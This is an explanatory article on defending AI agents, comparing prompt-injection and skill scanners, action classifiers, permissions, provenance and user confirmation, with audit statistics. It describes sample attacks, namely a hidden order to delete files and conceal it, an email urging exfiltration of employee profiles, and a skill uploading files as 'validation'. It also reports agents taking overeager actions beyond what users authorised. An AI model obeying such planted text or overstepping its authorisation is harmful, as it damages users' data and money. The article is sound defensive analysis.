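# Combining detector verdicts with permissions, provenance and user confirmation in AI agent security

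## What does a detector tell an operator, and what is a trust model?

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write text. It acts by calling tools, which are programs that can open a mailbox, run a command, edit a file or send money, using arguments the model chooses. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent more fully as a system built on a language model that perceives its environment, keeps state over many turns, plans towards a goal and changes its surroundings by calling tools or messaging other agents. The operator is whoever deploys the agent and sets its rules. Many operators also run detectors, software that labels a text, an add-on or an action as safe or dangerous, and they then have to decide how much to rely on those labels.

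For example, an AI office assistant at a small firm might read the shared mailbox, look up suppliers in the accounts, and send transfers with a payment tool that takes an account number and an amount. An employee asks it to pay the invoices due this week. An email in the mailbox, signed with a regular supplier's name, says the supplier has changed banks and asks the firm to use the new account details for an open invoice of €12,000. The supplier may have changed banks, or a fraudster may have written the email. Either way, the assistant has to enter an account number in the payment tool to pay the invoice.

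### How a stranger's words reach an agent

The employee's request and the supplier's email end up in the same context, the single stretch of text the model uses to determine what to do next. The lecture slides in UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta* point out that the model receives both as the same kind of tokens. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in something the agent reads, so that the agent follows it as if its user had written it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. In a simple example from the slides, a user asks for a summary of new mail. One message displays a notice about a missed delivery, and a hidden block in it orders the assistant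 to delete as many files as it can and never mention doing so.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the prompt injection attacks that work best in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories. One 2025 email, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring. Its action items mention that the reader's assistant has "full authorization" to fetch employee profiles and submit them to a compliance system. In testing where the user had asked only for research on the day's emails, the attack worked half the time.

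Skills give attackers a second way in. A skill is an installable bundle of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a task. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* sets out a format in which a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill at startup, and reads the rest of the file when a task seems to call for it. Authors publish skills in registries, which are public catalogues such as ClawHub, the one that serves the OpenClaw agent. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) give an example of a hostile skill that summarises spreadsheet files and, as its last step, tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address as "validation". Such a skill needs no malicious code, because the agent does the uploading with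 its own privileges.

### Before installation, while reading, before acting

Detectors differ in what they inspect and when. Those that examine skills before installation are usually called scanners. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes three that ClawHub runs side by side, which do not all inspect the same things. VirusTotal pools the results of around seventy antivirus engines and reputation services, and is good at finding known malware in bundled files. A static analyser matches patterns in code and text, such as dangerous shell commands or exposed passwords, regardless of the skill's purpose. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses rules and a language model to assess the skill's instructions and the powers it claims. All three examine the skill as published, and none fully observes what an agent does once it runs the skill.

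Other detectors work on text as the agent reads it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a probe scans web pages, files and tool outputs before they enter the agent's context. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a suspicious passage still reaches the agent, with a warning to go by what the user actually asked for. Google's Chrome browser is stricter. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a classifier that checks every page the agent sees and prevents actions based on content that it classifies as a deliberate attack.

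A third place for a detector is between the agent's decision and its execution. Claude Code also has one here, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that it has been extended to most of the product's plans. Standing rules allow harmless operations, such as reading a file, and a classifier examines each remaining action individually and allows or blocks it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and removes tool outputs because planted instructions would appear there. As a result, if the agent proposes to cancel a job by an identifier that the user never mentioned, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the identifier up or made it up.

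A "clean" verdict applies only to the input the detector scanned, at the time of the scan. A skill that passed its scan before installation can lead the agent months later to a hostile web page that the scanner never checked.

### From a score to a verdict

A detector's verdict is either a label (clean, suspicious or malicious) or a score cut at a threshold. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, another scanner in use on ClawHub, starts each skill at 100 points and subtracts a penalty for each finding based on its severity. It outputs only the score. Yang and colleagues needed a yes or a no for their tests, so they counted a skill as blocked at 60 points or fewer, which takes one high-severity finding or two medium-severity ones. Someone has to choose the threshold, and that choice determines which mistakes the detector makes.

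Suppose that a detector checks 100 emails, of which 10 are fraudulent. The figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Truly harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly bad items that the detector flags, which here is 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of truly harmless items that it leaves alone, which is 81 of 90, or 90%, so the false-positive rate is 10%. Both measures assume that an item's true status is known. An operator who sees only a flag needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged items that are truly bad. Here it is 8 of 17, or about 47%, so a flag is slightly more likely than not to be a false alarm, even though the detector catches 80% of frauds. Precision depends on the base rate, the share of bad items among everything the detector sees, which is 10%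 in the table. If fraud were rarer, the same detector would have lower precision. Of the 83 emails that the detector passed, 2 are fraudulent, so a clean verdict lowers the chance of fraud from 10% to about 2.4% but does not rule it out.

If the operator lowers the threshold for a flag so that the detector catches 9 of the 10 frauds but also flags 27 harmless emails, sensitivity rises to 90%, specificity drops to 70%, and precision falls to 9 in 36, or 25%. Anthropic faced the same trade-off with its action classifier. A second, more careful stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous "overeager" actions let through from 6.6% to 17%.

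All these rates depend on what counts as "truly bad", and studies of detectors define it differently. Yang and colleagues call a skill malicious if it is designed to compromise its user, and risky if it has a legitimate purpose but potentially damaging behaviour. They left risky skills out of their tests because the detectors do not explicitly distinguish the two. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) used a broader standard, asking human reviewers whether a skill raised a definite concern that warranted a person's attention. The same scanner could therefore do well by one standard and badly by the other.

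Koc and colleagues call a positive result "evidence to weigh". One skill in their data copies a user's meeting notes to local files using the user's own login session, and openly says so. The registry's verdict is clean, while SkillSpector gives the skill a score of 100 and a strong advisory. Koc and colleagues consider both results correct, because the advisory describes the power the user is giving the skill and isn't an accusation of wrongdoing.

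### Four questions

Computer security uses a narrower notion of trust than everyday speech, in which one either has trust or lacks it. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its glossary entry for *trust relationship* between an authority whose every statement others accept as a basis for action and one whose statements they accept only within a specific range. The small firm probably trusts its supplier in the second way. It will rely on the supplier for what was delivered and when, but should think harder before relying on an email for where to send the money. A trust model is the operator's explicit account of which sources and components to rely on for which actions, and on what evidence. It has to cover four questions for any step that an agent proposes.

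- Is this item dangerous? A detector gives an estimate.
- Is this action allowed here? A permission settles the matter. It is a rule, which software outside the model enforces, on the actions that an agent may take on particular resources.
- Where did this come from? Provenance is the record of the origin of a skill or a piece of data and of whatever has changed it since.
- Does the user want it? Confirmation is a request that the user approve a particular action before it runs. The agents in OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* often make such a request before they send an email or complete a purchase.

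Adding up detector verdicts, permissions, provenance and user confirmation as measures of a step's risk, without further conditions, would let a clean scan make up for a missing permission. SecurityWeek's account of NIST's zero-trust architecture (a design for networks that check each request for access) describes a variant that works by addition, applying weights and granting access once the total reaches a required score.

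Detector verdicts, permissions, provenance and user confirmations provide different kinds of information. A verdict of "dangerous" is a factual claim that can be false, which is why detectors have error rates. A permission may be unwise, but it can't be false, because the operator's decision is what makes the action allowed. Provenance concerns past events, and the record of them may be incomplete or forged. A confirmation expresses what the user wants, which may be something that will hurt them. Averaging the readings of four thermometers in one room gives a better estimate of the temperature, but averaging these four sources makes no sense because they don't measure the same thing.

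In practice, too, the answer to one of these questions can be reassuring while the answer to another is not. Koc and colleagues cite a skill for controlling a television device. A known maintainer of OpenClaw published it and its purpose is genuine, but the registry rates it suspicious because it contains poorly disclosed channels for remote commands. Its origin is good and its contents are worrying, and neither finding cancels the other. Permissions can vary even when the skill does not. Xiong and Zhang stress that the same text can have different permissions on different machines, because the host decides which tools are available and where they may run. A scanner that examines only the text cannot account for this. Claude Code's action classifier is the clearest example of how the answers can differ. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised the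 danger, such as a forced overwrite or a deletion, but misjudged whether something the user had said earlier amounted to consent.

The four questions are still related. Where a skill came from is also evidence about whether it is dangerous, and ClawHub's final review uses it that way. In Koc and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the registry's malicious verdicts rest on provenance, metadata and moderation history, with no positive result from any of the three scanners. Commercial detectors also mix the questions. Claude Code's classifier has a single prompt that covers destructive commands, the systems the user has marked as trusted and how to interpret the user's wishes, and it returns one yes or no. That may be sensible engineering, but an operator who sees only "blocked" cannot tell whether the command was blocked because it is destructive or because the user never asked for it, and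 the two cases call for different responses.

### What each could reveal about the supplier's email

A text detector could find a hidden order addressed to AI assistants, but the plainer version of the email contains only a claim about a bank account. An agent that copies the new number into the payment tool has arguably obeyed its user and acted on a false claim. If the fraudster's email matches, word for word, the one the supplier would have sent after a real change of bank, any detector that works from the wording alone must give both the same verdict. OpenAI makes the more general point that, against fully developed attacks, filtering inputs becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. A detector on actions, if it is built like Anthropic's, receives the employee's request to pay this week's invoices and a proposed transfer of €12,000, which is consistent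 with that request. Its input doesn't show whether the account number came from the firm's own records or from the email. Any scan of the skill that came with the payment tool took place before the email existed, so it couldn't have covered the email.

The permissions specify whether the assistant may send payments, up to what amount, whether it may pay only accounts already on file, and whether it may change those records. The operator can write all of these rules before any email arrives. The rules contain no information about whether the supplier is honest.

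Provenance would include the message's sending address and mail server, and whether that address has written before. If the system tracks data inside the agent, the record could also show that the account number in the payment tool came only from the body of an email. It could not show who was using the supplier's email account.

That leaves the employee, who knows she wants the invoice paid. She may also know that the supplier mentioned a new bank last month, or that its bookkeeper always phones about such changes. She can also call the supplier at the number in her firm's own files. If she has no such knowledge and doesn't call, and the confirmation window shows only a name, an amount and an account number, she has no better grounds for judging the account than the assistant had.

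## How often are the detectors right?

The sensitivity of the email detector in the example above was invented. To measure a real detector's sensitivity, someone has to decide which items are bad without looking at the detector's verdicts, and then count the detector's mistakes. This is slow, and few people have done it.

### An audit of ClawHub's scanners

Xiong and Zhang checked the accuracy of the three scanners whose results ClawHub showed in June 2026: a scanner built on a language model (LLM), a static analyser and VirusTotal. They started with the 61,990 skills that had a usable status from all three. To make sure reviewers would read the right files, they kept only skills whose current version matched a copy they had archived in March, down to the size and cryptographic hash of every file. That left 276 skills, of which at least one scanner had flagged 122.

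From this pool they drew 180 skills at random, 80 flagged and 100 unflagged, with at least one from every combination of scanner verdicts. Two annotators, with seven and five years of experience, labelled all 180 independently without seeing the scanners' output, then settled their disagreements by discussion. They flagged 69 and left 111 unflagged. Their flags meant "needs human review", not "malicious". They did not flag a skill just for having a powerful capability if its purpose, disclosure and safeguards looked adequate.

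The table gives the results as percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each reviewed skill is weighted by the number of skills in its group, so the rates describe all 276 skills in the pool.

| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 67.4 (56.1–78.2) | 61.1 (52.9–70.2) | 81.3 (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8 (57.3–91.9) | 21.7 (16.5–27.3) | 95.4 (92.0–98.6) |
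| VirusTotal | 50.7 (38.9–62.6) | 25.1 (19.4–31.1) | 84.5 (81.0–87.7) |

These rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39%, needed human review. The LLM scanner found roughly 65 of them and raised 32 false alarms. Static analysis found about 23, with 8 false alarms, and VirusTotal found about 27, with 26 false alarms. A clean VirusTotal verdict lowers the chance that a skill needs review only slightly, from 39% to 36%, while a clean verdict from the LLM scanner lowers it to about 23%. Among the skills that no scanner flagged, the annotators judged that a weighted 24% still needed review.

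The audit measures how safely an operator can skip inspecting a skill because it has a clean badge. It doesn't show that VirusTotal misses three-quarters of all malware, since a skill that copies private notes without saying so may contain no malware. The scanners' labels are also milder than "flagged" suggests. Xiong and Zhang counted both "suspicious" and "malicious" labels as flags, and across the registry the LLM scanner had labelled 22,862 skills suspicious and one malicious.

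The LLM scanner clearly finds more than the other two, but the intervals are wide enough that its precision could easily be the same as that of static analysis. The pool contains only skills that had not changed between March and June, so the rates may not hold for the other 61,714. The reference labels are the judgement of two people, and Xiong and Zhang disclose that the labelling departed from their planned protocol in places.

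### Why accuracy misleads

Developers of detectors that read text for prompt injection often report accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, on a balanced test set, which has about as many attacks as harmless texts. Suppose such a set has 500 of each. Detector A catches every attack but flags 50 harmless texts, while detector B flags no harmless texts but misses 50 attacks. Both score 95%. If the office assistant reads 1,000 harmless emails and records a day, detector A will raise about 100 false alarms daily and detector B none. Accuracy counts false alarms and missed attacks together, though their consequences are quite different, and weights them by the test set's even mix of attacks and harmless texts, which no mailbox has.

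Accuracy can also mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject challenge collected attempted attacks on a defended email assistant. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.814% of entries in the first phase and 0.337% in the second achieved everything the attacker wanted. A program that labelled every entry a failure would be more than 99% accurate at predicting which attacks succeed, even though it would miss every successful one.

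A better practice is to set the threshold so that the detector flags a small, fixed share of harmless items, usually 1%, and report the share of attacks it catches at that threshold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses this method because harmless prompts often make up most real traffic, and even a modest false-positive rate can then make a detector unusable. The paper also cites evidence that scores are too high when the test and training items come from the same collections.

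A 1% rate needs a unit, too. Some detectors cut a long document into many short windows and flag the document if any window looks bad. If each window has a false-positive rate *p* and the document has *N* windows, the rate for the whole document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

provided that the windows err independently. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) works this out for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows: at *p* = 1%, the detector would flag 98% of harmless documents. To hold the rate at 1% per document, *p* would have to be about 0.0025%, or one window in 40,000. Neighbouring windows resemble one another, so the real figure is probably less extreme, but a rate measured on short snippets says little about a long contract or email thread.

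### Detectors that read what the agent reads

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen detectors at a 1% false-positive rate on the material they would screen inside an agent. Much of that material is tool output, meaning the records, lists and confirmations that tools return to the agent. Two of the three test sets come from simulated-agent benchmarks: AgentDojo, which covers office, travel, banking and chat tasks, and τ-bench, which covers customer service for a retailer and an airline. Both supply the correct sequence of tool calls for each task. Liu ran those calls without a language model, which produced outputs that were harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks in the underlying data, ran the same calls again, and labelled any output that changed as injected. The third set, BIPIA, consists of emails, tables and programming answers, some with planted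 instructions.

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The last column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its default threshold, flagged at least one output. Liu counts these tasks as blocked.

| Detector | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | Harmless tasks blocked |
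|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Mozilla.ai compared nine open detectors in 2025 using BIPIA's email and table tasks and concluded that PIGuard detects planted instructions effectively. A team that chose PIGuard on that basis for an agent like AgentDojo's would have had almost no protection if it kept false alarms to a tolerable rate. Across all fifteen detectors, the correlation between their rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo is 0.01, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even between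 the two agent benchmarks, it is only 0.28.

PIGuard's training data accounts for much of this, since it contains 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The wording of an attack seems to matter less than the text around it. PIGuard had also trained on 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool outputs, it caught 52.1% of cases with those attacks and 55.8% of cases with attacks it hadn't trained on. Horizon-Labs trained on structured tool outputs with planted instructions and leads both agent benchmarks. Liu searched five of its public training sources for the benchmarks' attack texts and found no exact copies, but the search would have missed paraphrases.

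Detectors rank more consistently across the two agent benchmarks on false alarms than on detection, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for false alarms. A detector's false-alarm rate on ordinary prose does not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2 flags 1.2% of business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs. In one banking task, the user wants to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a short record with the message "Password updated.", and PIGuard gives it the maximum score of 1.00. An operator can easily measure false alarms by running a detector over the agent's own past tool outputs and counting the tasks it would have stopped.

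Liu also tried two general-purpose language models as judges. Each received the user's request and one tool output, and had to decide whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. They caught 54% to 78% of the attacks in the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. They also had instructions not to flag ordinary requests between people, which is what the supplier's email about a new bank account looks like.

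Every detection figure in the table is probably higher than it would be in real use. The attacks come from fixed templates, whereas a real attacker can adapt to the detector. Liu also chose each threshold using the same harmless items that were used for the test. Liu is the study's only author and discloses that an AI assistant wrote the code, ran the experiments and drafted the paper under Liu's direction. The scripts are public, so others can check the numbers.

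### Harmless text that looks like an attack

A supplier who writes "please ignore my previous email, the correct invoice is attached" is innocently using words that are common in attacks. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced NotInject, a test for such cases. Its developers compared known attacks with ordinary user inputs, picked out the words much more frequent in the attacks, and had language models write harmless sentences containing them. NotInject has three sets of 113 sentences, with one trigger word per sentence in the first set, two in the second and three in the third.

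*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports NotInject results for several general safety classifiers. Granite's false-positive rate rose from 1.77% with one trigger word to 10.62% (12 of 113 sentences) with three. Qwen3Guard's rose from zero to 3.54%, and WildGuard's from 0.88% to 2.65%. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper proposes, raised no false alarms. A classifier that never flagged anything would also raise no false alarms, so a NotInject score is useful only alongside a sensitivity figure.

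Prompts written for a test may also be easier to classify correctly than what people really type. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained three detectors and searched public collections of conversations and instructions for harmless prompts that touch on security, system prompts or model behaviour, selecting 872. The best detector scored above 0.98 on its ordinary test set by F1, which combines precision *P* and sensitivity *S* as 2*PS*/(*P* + *S*) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. But it flagged 31% of the 872 harmless prompts.

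Raising the threshold did not help much. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on five training runs of their neural detectors, and none kept F1 at 0.95 or more while flagging at most 10% of these prompts. Many harmless prompts received even very high attack scores. In one run on a larger harmless set, which added 600 prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, the best detector scored 32% of the prompts at 0.9 or higher. Extra training on harmless examples in the same style as those 600 removed nearly all the false alarms on the written prompts but left most of those on the collected prompts. A plain keyword matcher, included as a lower bound, caught 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set and still flagged 23% of the larger harmless set, apparently because words about security are enough to trigger it.

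These prompts are a stress test, and Shire and Kim do not present the rates as a forecast for everyday traffic. A law firm's mailbox and a security team's chat would produce very different rates. Attacks mislabelled as harmless are unlikely to explain the result, because a second annotator relabelled 200 of the harmless prompts without seeing the earlier labels or any detector's output, and agreed on 199.

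A change of subject can make a detector miss attacks or flag harmless text. DistilBERT, a smaller model that Shire and Kim trained, caught nearly every attack phrased in medical, legal or financial language but only 43.5% of those phrased in programming terms. It also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless legal passages, though this rate varied widely between training runs.

Two of the products in Liu's table also appear in *PIDS-Bench*, with very different results. ProtectAI v2 caught 85.8% of the attacks in Shire and Kim's ordinary test set at its default threshold, but only 0.5% on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate. Prompt Guard 2 caught 36.9% in the first test and 69.4% in the second. The thresholds differ as well as the texts, so the pairs are not strictly comparable, but they make it hard to state a detector's sensitivity without naming the test. Shire and Kim point out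 that outsiders cannot verify the vendors' published results for ProtectAI's model and a rival, DeBERTa-PI, because the test sets are private.

### Detectors that judge actions

Most published error rates for classifiers that approve or block an agent's actions come from the companies that sell those classifiers. The 0.4% false-positive rate of Claude Code's action classifier comes from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's own employees. The classifier missed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%), collected from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30% from sampling error alone, and the sample cannot include dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out.

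Anthropic's later tests are larger and more artificial. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, and the classifier blocked 937 of those commands, or 89%. Anthropic gives no false-positive rate alongside this figure. At Anthropic's invitation, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, counting both the attacks Apollo had shared and those it had withheld. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against three recent Claude models. No attacks succeeded with the classifier on, but only 0.09% succeeded with it off, so the result mostly reflects the models'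 own resistance.

OpenAI has a comparable reviewer in its programming agent, Codex, which works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what its commands can reach. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a separate agent approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), a blog post on configuring Codex, relays OpenAI's own figures for the reviewer's sensitivity: 90.3% for overeager actions, 99.3% for prompt injections and 96.1% on a test called MonitoringBench. OpenAI's 90.3% and Anthropic's 83% (17% missed) come from different collections of actions, so they cannot be used to judge which product is better.

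The same post reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that reached it. This approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, since a reviewer that approved everything would reach 100%. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, describes the feature as "not a deterministic security guarantee" and notes that it evaluates an action only when the agent asks to cross a boundary.

Tests by outsiders give much worse results for Claude Code's classifier. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a set of 128 prompts for four routine jobs, such as clearing out old code branches or cancelling a computing job. The prompts vary in how precisely they name the target, how much the action could affect and how sensitive the environment is. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, Claude Code let through 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user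 had authorised, a miss rate of 81.0%, and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones, or 19.8%. The miss rate was high partly because standing rules allow edits to files inside the project, so 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. Among the 160 that did, the miss rate was still 70.3%, and the false-positive rate was 31.9%.

The 17% and 81% miss rates could both be right. Anthropic collected dangerous actions that somebody had noticed at the time, while many AmPermBench prompts are deliberately vague, so the agent has to guess how far its authority extends. An operator whose staff give vague instructions should probably expect a higher miss rate than Anthropic's. How much higher is unclear, because the AmPermBench labels come from Claude Opus, with human verification.

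*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't need a judge to decide the right answer. A user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool's code quietly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but harmless code inside the tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. With Claude Code's classifier in place, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the classifier blocked 3.9% of the twins. In a different agent program with no approver, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. TS-Guard, a guard model that scores proposed tool calls, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and 8.8% of the twins, so its verdicts did not help distinguish dangerous tasks from safe ones.

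A strict detector can reduce harm but still block many safe tasks. When Wu and colleagues gave a language model the full conversation and asked it to approve or block, harm fell to 17.6%, but the model also blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. They then ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace first and showed the model what had changed. With this evidence of the command's effects, which it had lacked before, the model blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins. The office assistant's bank transfers would be harder to test in a copy.

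Wu and colleagues have a stake in the outcome because they proposed Caper, the method that runs the command first. They also ran Claude Code's classifier on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and used a third company's model as the agent, so the 62.7% is not the error rate of the product Anthropic sells.

### Few independent human labels

Among these studies, only the audit of ClawHub compared deployed detectors with labels that people had assigned to both good and bad items without seeing the verdicts. It covers 276 skills from one registry. Shire and Kim's blind check covered only harmless prompts. Liu's labels follow from how the test was built, so they are reliable but cover only attacks that have already been published. Koc and colleagues studied ClawHub on a larger scale, but they used the registry's automated final verdict as their reference and left human judgement to later work.

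Even less evidence is available for closed products. Liu could not include detectors that companies offer only as a paid service. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has released an open test set of real incidents that would let outsiders repeat the measurements of its action reviewer. Anthropic's two posts on the subject give no error rate for the probe that scans incoming text. The attacks in AgentDojo, τ-bench and BIPIA are instructions planted for the assistant to follow. The supplier's email can give a false account number without containing such instructions, so a detector's score on these tests does not show how often it would catch the false number.

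## Does running several detectors solve the problem?

The best scanner in the ClawHub audit missed about four in ten of the skills that needed review. An operator might add more scanners, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss. This helps less if the scanners often miss the same items.

### How much the scanners overlap

Koc and colleagues compared the results of VirusTotal, the static analyser and SkillSpector on 67,453 skills in a snapshot of ClawHub taken on 31 May 2026. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, or 52.8%. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and just 468 (0.69% of the registry) were flagged by all three. For any pair of scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged.

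Two scanners will sometimes agree by chance, so Koc and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of skills on which two scanners give the same result, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each had flagged the same number of skills but chosen them at random. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Static analysis and SkillSpector agree on 55.1% of skills, compared with 51.1% expected by chance, so their κ is 0.082. This is the highest κ among the three pairs, and the lowest is 0.045.

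These figures overstate how much the scanners disagree. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the registry and static analysis only 6.6%, so their overlap could not have exceeded 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, compared with the 49% expected by chance. It also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from SkillSpector raising advisories on about half of all skills.

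The scanners also look for different things. The table shows the share of skills that each one flagged, grouped by the registry's final verdict.

| Registry's verdict | Skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% |

The pattern fits what each scanner inspects. Malware usually sits in bundled code, while the registry often rates a skill suspicious because its powers are broad or poorly disclosed. SkillSpector alone would have flagged 14 of the 206 malicious skills, and VirusTotal alone would have missed 87% of the suspicious ones.

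However, the verdicts in the left-hand column come from the registry's automated review, in which an OpenAI model takes the scanners' results as input. VirusTotal's 72.8% may partly reflect how much weight that model gives it. Koc and colleagues raise a similar concern about SkillSpector, which relies partly on a language model. The percentages in the table depend on the verdicts, but the overlap counts don't.

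VirusTotal did far worse on a different collection of malicious skills, flagging none of the 91 tested in *AgentTrap* (2026). A language-model judge built for the same study flagged 80 of them, along with 2 of 50 harmless skills. Adding VirusTotal to that judge would have caught nothing extra. Whether two scanners complement each other can therefore depend on the set of attacks.

Flags on Skills.sh, a registry that lists skills hosted on GitHub, follow a similar pattern. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills. The registry itself had chosen three of the scanners, and the other two were Cisco's Skill Scanner and an analyser that the researchers built on GPT-5.3. Together, the scanners flagged 8,402 skills. Of these, 6,032 (72%) were flagged by only one scanner, 741 by three or more, and 33 by all five.

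Low overlap could mean that each scanner finds real problems the others miss, or that each raises its own false alarms. It's impossible to tell which from flag counts alone. Xiong and Zhang make this point about their own June data, in which ClawHub's three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 skills. Telling the two apart requires knowing which skills are actually bad.

### When miss rates can be multiplied

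Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of fraudulent emails. Multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss only 4%. This is correct only if, among fraudulent emails, a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. The general formula has a second term:

P(both miss | bad) = *m*₁*m*₂ + Cov(*M*₁, *M*₂ | bad)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two miss rates, and *M*₁ and *M*₂ equal 1 when the corresponding detector misses an item and 0 when it catches it. The covariance is the correlation ρ between the misses multiplied by √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)). In this example, a correlation of 0.5 adds 8 percentage points, so both detectors miss 12% of frauds, three times the estimate from multiplying the miss rates. If they miss exactly the same frauds, the joint rate is 20% and the second detector adds nothing. The covariance can also be negative, because two detectors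 that specialise in different frauds might never miss the same one.

Multiplying miss rates is valid only if the detectors' misses are independent given that the item is bad. Kappa measures agreement over all items, including harmless ones, so a kappa near zero doesn't establish this.

Misses can be correlated even between unrelated detectors, because some bad items are harder to catch than others. Suppose half of all frauds are crude and half are plausible, and every detector misses 10% of the crude ones and 90% of the plausible ones. Each detector then misses 50% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each type, two detectors both miss 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 41% of frauds, rather than the 25% given by multiplying their overall miss rates. Ten detectors would all miss about 17%, rather than 0.1%.

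Software engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program separately and the computer uses the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

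The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed together. This may be because the students found similar parts of the problem difficult. In a questionnaire, they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts had been hardest.

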